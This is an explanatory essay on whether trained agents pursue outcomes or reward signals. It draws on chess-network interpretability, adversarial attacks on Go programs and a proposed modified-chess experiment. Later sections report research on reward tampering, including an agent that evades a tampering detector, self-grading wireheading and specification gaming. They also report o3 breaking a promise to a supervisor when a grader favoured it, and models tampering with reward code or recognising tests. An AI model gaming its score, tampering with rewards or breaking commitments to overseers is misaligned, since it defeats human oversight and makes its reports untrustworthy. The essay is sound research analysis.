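A system that compares futures needs a standard for comparing them. Write $F_a$ for the future that it expects after move $a$, and $U$ for the standard. It then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, U(F_a)$$

Under a world-based motivation, $U$ might be 1 if the opponent ends up in checkmate, while under a signal-based one it would be the number that the computer records. In the knight puzzle, the move to g6 leads to both checkmate and a recorded win for White, so a network with either motivation would choose it. Researchers would find the same rook move stored on h4 in either case.

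The network may also have no such standard. If the critic is right, the network links certain positions to certain moves because those moves did well in training, without comparing futures. Only the tree search would do that, and its standard is known, since it uses the value estimates and the exact results of finished games.

Even a network that searched might not contain a $U$ that anyone could find. Jenner expected any search inside Leela to be full of chess-specific shortcuts, and pointed out that it could work without representing the objective of winning anywhere. Some safety researchers hope to find a "goal slot" in a trained network, where they could read or replace its objective. Jenner thought Leela was unlikely to have one.

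Leela's look-ahead is even harder to interpret as a sign of motive because of how its policy head learns. Like the larger Leela transformer, Jenner and colleagues' network learned from another model's search results, which *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes as imitation. The policy head may compute future moves only because they help it predict what a search would choose, much as a commentator can foresee a combination without caring who wins. Detecting a coming checkmate likewise helps the value head forecast the result. All of these findings are therefore consistent with the view that board concepts only show what predicts winning.

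Look-ahead still gives a little support to those who see the concepts as evidence against reward-seeking. In some positions, the network's choice depends on a specific future state of the board, which is a closer link between representation and choice than any probe for material provides. But they would also need to argue that this future state matters for its own sake and not for the result it produces. When asked about using such methods to uncover an AI's plans, Jenner said the Leela findings would not have revealed whether the network was really trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually goes along with winning.

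The same discussion suggested, more hopefully, that if researchers could identify the expected future that led an AI to choose an action, they might learn what it was planning without finding an explicit objective. For the apple-picking robot, it would be very informative to know whether it expected apples in the crate or its own arm on the scale. Leela's network can represent only futures on a chessboard, where the two motivations always call for the same future.

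## What the networks do when familiar board features mislead

A player with more material and a safer king usually wins, so a network could do well in most games by favouring material and king safety. In some positions, though, the safe move loses or a large material lead doesn't help. These positions can show whether a network chooses moves because they lead to a win or only because they favour material and king safety.

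### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues looked at what Leela's smaller transformer would play if it stopped computing early. The policy head normally reads only the last layer of the torso. They let the network run up to a chosen layer, zeroed out everything the later layers would add, and passed the result to the unchanged policy head. The network rescales its numbers after every step, and they kept this rescaling in the later layers because the policy head was trained on numbers that had been through it.

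This technique, the logit lens, comes from research on language models. Some versions train an extra decoder to predict the network's final output from a middle layer's activations. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this because they wanted to study any disagreement between the middle layers and the output, and a decoder trained this way would mask it.

The moves read from each layer are good enough to play whole games with. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers (numbered from 0), the rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1082 after layer 10. It then rose quickly, to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Early layers tend to favour captures, and later ones give more weight to checks and quieter plans. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking, so the last layers mostly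 reorder the moves instead of reinforcing an earlier choice.

Sometimes the reordering moves the right answer out of first place. In a forgotten puzzle, the winning first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these among about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using difficulty filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required that the full network, given the right first move, assign more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that met the same conditions.

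In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material balance drops below where it started. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. More than three quarters of the correct first moves are captures, and a similar share are checks. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network chooses a quiet move instead.

### A checkmate that the last layers drop

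In one of these puzzles, Black can force mate in two by giving up the queen for a piece on f1. Stockfish puts Black more than four pawns behind after any other move. These are the probabilities, in per cent, that the network gives to the sacrifice and to two queen retreats:

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
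| Layer 10 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 37.0 | 24.7 |

The network ends up moving its queen to safety at c8, which loses.

The top row is a reason for caution. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability, so the network is right at that point only because the winning move happens to be a capture. If all forgotten puzzles were like this, the later layers would just be correcting a crude preference for captures that had happened to give the right move.

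Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In the mate in two, they cut the single attention weight that links the square of Black's second move to the square of the first, and the final probability of the sacrifice fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. They then took the 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. When they cut the same weight, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut the other 4,095 weights in that attention head. Cutting a matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent.

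So look-ahead supports the earlier answer in a good share of cases. The true share may be higher, because the information can travel by other routes, but the experiments don't rule out lucky guesses in many of the remaining cases.

The network often drops the solution very late. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, in which the squares exchange information. The only step left that could displace it is the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

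### Steering against safety

To find out what the last layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves preferred at each layer would change Stockfish's concept scores. For a concept $c$ and layer $\ell$, the concept preference is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Suppose a sacrifice would lower the player's king safety by 40 points and a quiet move would raise it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a preference of $-32 + 2 = -30$. If the final output gives them 0.1 and 0.9, its preference is $-4 + 9 = 5$. (These numbers are invented.)

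This measure depends only on the moves that a layer favours and on Stockfish's scores, whereas a probe looks for the concept inside the network. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and became less likely to favour moves that create threats or expose the enemy king.

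The next step was to push the network the other way. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues worked out which change to the activations would raise the final output's concept preference fastest, averaged this direction over ordinary positions, and scaled it to a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. They then changed the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every square to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{h}\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

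where $\bar{h}$ is the average length of a square's activation vector at that layer. A negative $\alpha$ makes the network favour the concept less.

The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Random directions helped much less.

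Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safe play override solutions the network has already computed. The steering results support this, but they don't isolate the cause. The steering vector was half as long as the activations themselves, which is a large change. In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost anything that makes the network more aggressive should help. The best setting also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it wasn't only restoring earlier answers.

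Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection by measuring how well each concept picks out captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that did this better tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But reducing concern for the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts, and by a wider margin than for any other concept. So something close to safety seems to matter, beyond a general reluctance to capture or give check. The layer-by-layer forgetting also appears in other Leela networks, but they ran the steering experiments on only one.

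### What the value head gets right

The policy and value heads appear to contradict each other. The value head favours the right move in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. In the mate in two, it gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the queen takes on f1, and a 98.9 per cent chance of losing after the retreat to c8. This does not necessarily mean that the policy head follows habits that usually win while the value head evaluates the moves correctly.

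That is only partly right, because the comparison uses positions after the move. Before the queen moves, the value head gives Black a 96.0 per cent chance of losing. Across all forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6 per cent before the right move to 75.6 per cent after it. The value head can rate the position as winning after the sacrifice, but usually not a move earlier.

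The value head's earlier estimate, a 21.6 per cent chance of winning, is close to what one would expect if the move were sampled from the policy head's probabilities. On average, the policy head gives the solution a probability of 16.9 per cent, and the value head gives about a 75.7 per cent chance of winning after it. The solution therefore contributes $0.169 \times 0.757$, or about 12.8 percentage points, and the other moves contribute 10.2, for a total of 23.0 per cent.

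But Leela uses search to choose its moves in training games, and the search would rarely miss these solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search, with its original settings, on each forgotten puzzle. On average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. A forecast that matched the results of such games would be much closer to 75 per cent than to 21.6 per cent, so the value head is also wrong about the puzzle position itself.

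The same experiment shows that the training objective does not cause these errors. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the policy head towards the right move. In 77.5 per cent of the puzzles, the moves read after layer 13 match the search better than the final output does. The last layer therefore makes the network's choices worse on these puzzles, though it adds almost 600 rating points in the tournament. It has learned something that helps in ordinary positions, and it also applies this in rare positions where it doesn't help.

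With search, the engine can recover quickly. In AlphaZero's selection rule, an untried move starts with a value of 0. Suppose $C = 2.5$ and the search has tried the policy head's three favourite moves in the mate in two once each, with values of about −0.99. The scores for the best of them and for the sacrifice are then

- queen to c8: $-0.99 + 2.5 \times 0.370 \times \sqrt{3}/2 = -0.19$
- queen takes on f1: $0 + 2.5 \times 0.058 \times \sqrt{3}/1 = 0.25$

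so the fourth simulation tries the sacrifice. The value head rates the resulting position at nearly +1, and the search keeps returning to it. Leela gives untried moves a different starting value, so its count may differ. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine does recover forgotten puzzles with enough search, but that it would need less if it took its priors from layer 13.

The policy head alone seems to favour a safe queen over checkmate, but the same network plays the mate when it is used with search. This difference matters for anyone trying to infer goals from behaviour.

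### Fortresses

A search can't correct the network so easily when the value estimate is wrong throughout a line of play, because averaging many estimates doesn't remove an error they share. Fortresses often cause this kind of error. In a fortress, one side is far behind in material but has a defence that the other side can't break through, so the game is a draw even though the material count suggests a clear win.

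In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 positions that people had collected or composed to confuse chess engines, including fortresses and positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 3.64 per cent. In one example, White has only two legal moves and both draw, but the value head predicted a win for White after either. The search corrected that estimate to a draw. In Penrose's original position, White draws by moving the king to a light square and loses otherwise. The value head predicted a win in this position, and the search predicted a loss.

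The mistakes largely disappeared when AlphaZero could practise on the puzzle positions. Zahavy and colleagues trained another version that started some of its self-play games from these positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96.23 per cent of them. When they trained on a random part of the set and tested on the rest, it solved 88.24 per cent, but when they trained on one Penrose position and tested on another, it solved only 11.76 per cent. AlphaZero can therefore learn to judge such positions, but what it learns generalises only narrowly.

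The expected-result formula explains why ordinary training would neglect them. Suppose that one position in 2,000 with a big material lead is a fortress worth 0, and that the others are worth 0.95 on average. Learning to recognise fortresses would lower the squared error for positions of this kind by

$$\frac{1}{2000} \times \frac{1999}{2000} \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.00045$$

In the earlier invented example with four kinds of position, learning to count material lowered the error by 0.122, about 270 times as much as learning about fortresses did. A network with limited capacity therefore gains little overall accuracy from learning about fortresses, even though its evaluation is badly wrong whenever one occurs.

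Leela has similar trouble with fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson altered fortresses by adding or removing pieces and tested several versions of Leela on them. Even the best version didn't solve all of them after a million simulations, and Leela sometimes chose the right move while misjudging the position.

Newer networks can do much better in some positions. In a tournament game against Stockfish, Leela built a fortress in a lost position and drew. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that a transformer with 243 million parameters, given a critical position from that game, estimated a 76.3 per cent chance of a draw and gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, rated its own side seven pawns ahead. Its estimate stayed above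 three pawns for more than 100 moves, and a three-pawn lead on its scale normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning.

In another of Monroe and Chalmers's examples, Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn, and the network gives Black a 40.3 per cent chance of winning and a 5.6 per cent chance of losing. When they removed a white pawn, which improves Black's material but lets the rook escape, the chance of a Black win fell to 17.1 per cent and the probability of the trapping move fell from 37 to under 5 per cent. The value estimate therefore depends on much more than a count of pieces. But these positions were chosen to show the network at its best, so they don't reveal how often it would misjudge a fortress.

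### Attacks on Go programs

Composed puzzles depend on people guessing where a program is weak. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated that search in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

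The opponent wins without playing good Go. In its best-known attack, it lets KataGo's stones form a large closed loop and then surrounds the loop. KataGo doesn't protect the loop until it is too late, and loses stones that a competent amateur would have saved. The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. This suggests that such programs share a weakness.

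KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. This helped, but not enough. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes later attempts to beat the retrained versions:

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between these versions, the developer had added positions from two newer attacks, including the one that won 65 per cent of its games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another attacker then succeeded with a bigger, more oblong loop. The lower success rates suggest that the training made the attack harder. But the changed shape suggests that KataGo had learned more about the loops it was shown than about the danger to loops in general, much like AlphaZero with the Penrose positions.

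The attackers could train against KataGo until they found a strategy that worked, so these percentages don't measure how often it makes such mistakes in ordinary games. They do show that a program can be superhuman in the positions it usually encounters and still rely on features that an opponent can exploit.

### How the three views fare

None of these cases helps to separate the win from the reward signal, because the result on the board matches the recorded result in all of them. They therefore don't weaken the view that chess can't settle the question.

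The forgotten puzzles are mixed evidence for the view that board concepts count against reward-seeking. They fit Turner's expectation that training strengthens whatever tends to accompany success. A policy head that retreats its queen instead of giving mate is not working out how to get the highest reward, but it is not aiming at checkmate either. Supporters of the view could say that it aims at safety, and the steering experiment, unlike the probes, provides evidence that its choices depend on a preference close to a human concept. But a network without any aims could behave the same way if it had learned that a search usually prefers safe moves.

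The view that the concepts only show what predicts winning best explains the mistakes. If it is right, a network will go wrong in positions where a useful feature stops predicting the result and training included few such examples, and more examples should help. AlphaZero's improvement on the Penrose set supports both predictions. KataGo is harder to explain, because training on one form of the attack left it vulnerable to another, but a network that learns whatever features fit its examples might well behave this way.

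That success concerns how the networks judge positions, and a program that sought only the recorded result would make the same mistakes.

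## Experiments that could tell the two kinds of motivation apart

Unlike AlphaZero, many newer AI systems can see or affect the signal used to score them. A programming agent, for example, may be able to open the tests that will score its work. Even a complete account of what the chess networks aim at might therefore tell us little about such agents. To learn what these agents aim at, researchers need to study systems in which the score can differ from the outcome it is meant to measure.

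### What a decisive test needs

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as every goal for which all of the trained agent's actions in training were the best available. In CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. As with the star that was always on the right, only moving the coin can show which goal an agent has learned.

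A test that separates a world-based motivation from a signal-based one has to meet three conditions:

- The agent can represent the signal, because it either receives the signal as an input or has learned about it.
- Some of the agent's actions change the signal without bringing about the intended outcome.
- In some test situations the signal and the outcome disagree, so the agent has to give up one to get the other.

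Ordinary chess fails the first two, and its few disagreements between board and record are too slight to help.

Researchers also have to stop training before the test. If the agent keeps learning while tampering increases its reward, training will strengthen tampering regardless of what the agent aimed at before, so the test will create the behaviour it was meant to detect.

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes one such test. An agent sees its latest reward in its input during training, and the researchers then alter the reward it sees. If the agent has stored its goal in its parameters, it should keep pursuing the original reward or do badly on both the original and altered rewards, whereas an agent that has learned to look up its goal in the input should pursue the altered reward.

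### A modified game of chess

An experiment on a small chess network could meet all three conditions. The one described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The researchers add one grid to the network's input and fill it with the game result currently stored in the computer. This display stays at 0 until checkmate, then changes to +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Resignation is switched off, so the display and the board agree in every training game.

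AlphaZero's search scores checkmates by the rules. Keeping that feature would determine the experiment's result in advance, because a programmer would already have chosen the board over the display. In this version, the network must also evaluate finished positions, so the researchers include them in its training data.

After training, the researchers freeze the network and mark one square as a switch. A player who moves a piece there ends the game and sets the display to +1 for their own side. Checkmate still ends the game but no longer changes the display. The search tries out moves on a copy of the game, so it can show the network the position and display that each move would produce. In every test position, White can either give checkmate or reach the marked square.

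Suppose that the value head rates finished positions, from White's standpoint, by

$$v = \tanh(aM + bD)$$

where $M$ is 1 if White has given checkmate, −1 if Black has and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the display. $M$ and $D$ are always equal in training, so training determines only the sum $a + b$. If the sum is 2.65, a win gets a value of 0.99 however the total is divided. In the test, checkmate alone is worth $\tanh a$ and the switch alone $\tanh b$, so the division decides which one the search prefers.

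Gradient descent would probably favour whichever signal is easier to use. If the display reaches the value head $k$ times as strongly as the checkmate does, each training step changes the display's weight $k$ times as much. If both weights start at zero, the display ends up contributing $k^2$ times as much to the total. With $k = 3$, the display contributes 2.385 and checkmate 0.265, which gives values of 0.98 for the switch and 0.26 for checkmate. The network would then favour the switch only because a grid of identical numbers is easier to detect than a checkmate.

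To reduce this problem, the researchers could borrow a suggestion from *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* and add noise to the display or pass it through a random neural network. If this made the display three times weaker than checkmate, the two values would be reversed. The three views then predict roughly the following:

| Measurement | Concepts count against reward-seeking | Concepts show only what predicts winning | Chess cannot separate win and signal |
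|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for king safety, r² | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value of checkmate, display at 0 | 0.98 | 0.26 with a plain display, 0.98 with a scrambled one | 0.98 in some training runs, 0.26 in others |
| Value of the switch, no checkmate | 0.26 | 0.98 with a plain display, 0.26 with a scrambled one | 0.26 in some training runs, 0.98 in others |
| Tests in which White gives checkmate | 95% | 5% with a plain display, 95% with a scrambled one | 95% in some training runs, 5% in others |

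The two views accept the same probe results but interpret them differently. One view takes the concepts as evidence against reward-seeking, because training strengthens the computations that lead to wins, and these concern the board, since the display is blank until the game is over. The other holds that the concepts show only what predicts winning, because the value head relies on whatever makes forecasting easiest. If winning and the reward signal always coincide in chess, the goal of winning and the goal of getting the signal fit the training games equally well, so small differences between networks could determine which goal each one learns.

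In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen points out that a chess player seeking reward could be uncertain whether anything besides winning would earn it. Such a player would have a reason to try the switch. If a small frozen network never tried it, that would not refute Cohen's argument, which concerns capable agents that form and test hypotheses.

### Results that would settle little

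If the total divided evenly, checkmate and the switch would each get a value of 0.87, and the choice between them would depend on noise. The test would also be the first time the display showed a win without a checkmate, so the network's response might mean very little.

If the switch didn't affect the network's behavior, the network might not have encoded what the display showed. The researchers could check this with a probe, then edit the activations along the probe's direction and see whether $v$ changes. They would also have to leave the search on. The policy head was never trained to prefer the marked square, so its failure to do so would show only that it lacked this training.

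Even a strong preference for the switch would have more than one possible explanation. The researchers could replace the display with a lamp that lights up at checkmate but has no connection to the stored result. The network would receive the same numbers as before, so training would produce the same network. A preference for the switch would therefore show only that the network follows something that always accompanied reward. Turner's account allows for this, and the lamp, like the king, is part of the network's environment.

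The test would be stronger if the network were trained on many games with different winning conditions but one shared display. If it then gave up a win in an unfamiliar game to change the display, attachment to some feature of chess would be a poor explanation.

### Agents that could change their own reward

Researchers have built simpler environments in which agents can interfere with their reward. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used a three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the reward. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also change the encoded reward by pushing the blocks. An agent trained on the encoded reward tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0, while one trained on the true reward disturbed them in 6 per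 cent and earned an average of 14.8.

They also used a trained detector to penalise tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

These results are strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce tampering when tampering is easy and is rewarded. They don't show that the agent wanted a high signal. The blocks were movable throughout training, so the agent might have learned to aim for a particular arrangement of blocks, which is itself a state of the world.

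Another of their experiments supports this caution. The agent received feedback on an action sampled separately from the one it took, so training no longer favoured an action because it tampered. One version of this method cut the tampering rate to 6 per cent and earned 13.7, although the blocks were just as easy to move.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave small agents three artificial needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total drive $D$ is the sum of their squares, or 0.75. The agents receive the fall in $D$ at each step as an extra reward. Over an episode of $T$ steps these rewards add up to

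$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

so relieving the needs can never earn more than 0.75. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 more. Some agents also had a button that set all their needs to zero. Everitt and colleagues would classify it as tampering with the reward function's input, because it leaves the function itself unchanged.

In a task of finding a key and unlocking a door, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the button and only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents trained with the button were poor at getting reward, though their behavior may look like addiction. On every layout that Metoyer sampled, an agent could have earned at least 1.46, counting later rewards slightly less, by pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal. The trained agents averaged about 0.7.

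Their behaviour was also close to random. The median entropy of their choices was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings of the first task, where choosing evenly among the seven actions would give 1.95. They pressed the button on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for random play. An agent that competently sought the signal would have solved the task, so Metoyer's results show that access to the signal can ruin learning without producing an agent that seeks it. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs of the one setting where Metoyer tried it.

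Language models can also learn to inflate their own scores. Africa and Ting trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own answers (*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, 2025). When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward was an outside score, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

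In a control condition, the models still graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward. Their grades on summarisation were too high by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades did affect the reward. Overconfidence can therefore account for more than half of the inflation. The rest came from training on the grades, but Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, which can produce this effect in a model that has no representation of reward.

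### Language models that exploit their scoring

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models in more varied settings than earlier work, measuring how often they exploit flawed scoring in eight environments. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 per cent. So training can increase exploitation, but a model might exploit a flaw because it misunderstands the task or has learned a particular trick, rather than because it seeks reward.

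*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of small safety tests into text. In one, an agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on a hidden measure of real watering. The observed reward could have reached about 55, so the model fell far short of making full use of the bucket. The prompts didn't tell the models the goal. In another test, telling a model to complete laps of a track raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, which suggests that some apparent exploitation is just confusion about the task.

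More direct tampering is rare. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the experiment that Turner cited, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit before getting access to their reward code. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the tampering persisted after retraining, but that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. The motive is also often unclear, because in many transcripts the reward code returned −10 every time and Claude treated this as a bug to fix.

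### Changing what a model believes about its reward

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons" in language models whose activations predict how much reward to expect, and "dopamine neurons" that track errors in that prediction. A system with either kind of motivation could use such neurons, just as it could use a value head like AlphaZero's.

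Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to a decisive test. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores a model's output. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and research papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards some feature $f$ and company leaders who prefer its opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

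$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{leaders want } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's work has the feature. The conflict is essential, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. The documents also never described an AI following these preferences, since the model could simply have imitated it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

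| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap also grew on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

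The method also gave sensible results on models whose behaviour was already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original. In a similar comparison, the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose less, from 2 points to 15.

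This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its score, at least as a means, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. It also doesn't refute Turner's prediction about direct reward optimisation, because the o3 model broke its promise in order to complete the task and did nothing to the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also describe internal evidence from Anthropic's reports on its models. Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from other environments, and this distinction grows during training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. However, a model may use what it knows about a grader to work out what the task requires.

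### Why language models are an imperfect test

The rise in o3's gap may partly reflect text about reward that the model was trained on before its reinforcement learning. Turner changed his mind about language models because they are exposed to such text. The rise doesn't show whether an agent that started from random parameters would develop the idea of seeking reward.

Models may also recognise the tests. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on documents, partly because models can treat a preference stated in a prompt as a trap. In one example, a model chose the user's preference because it thought the graders would reward that choice. OpenAI found that late in o3's training, the model's reasoning about tests was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training.

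Turner's distinction between exploiting a flawed score and wanting a high one matters here too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, Højmark and colleagues point out that neither implies the other. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests without thinking about reward, and a model that seeks reward may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

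Even when a model pursues its score, the reason may be unclear. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests in which a user's instruction conflicts with a hint about what earns reward. Late in training, o3 often followed the hint when its label was "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". The model was clearly responding to the label's meaning, but it might have pursued the score for its own sake or to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. The researchers had no reliable way to tell which.

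The modified chess network would avoid these problems, since it was not trained on text about reward or safety tests. But it might be too simple to represent what the display stands for.
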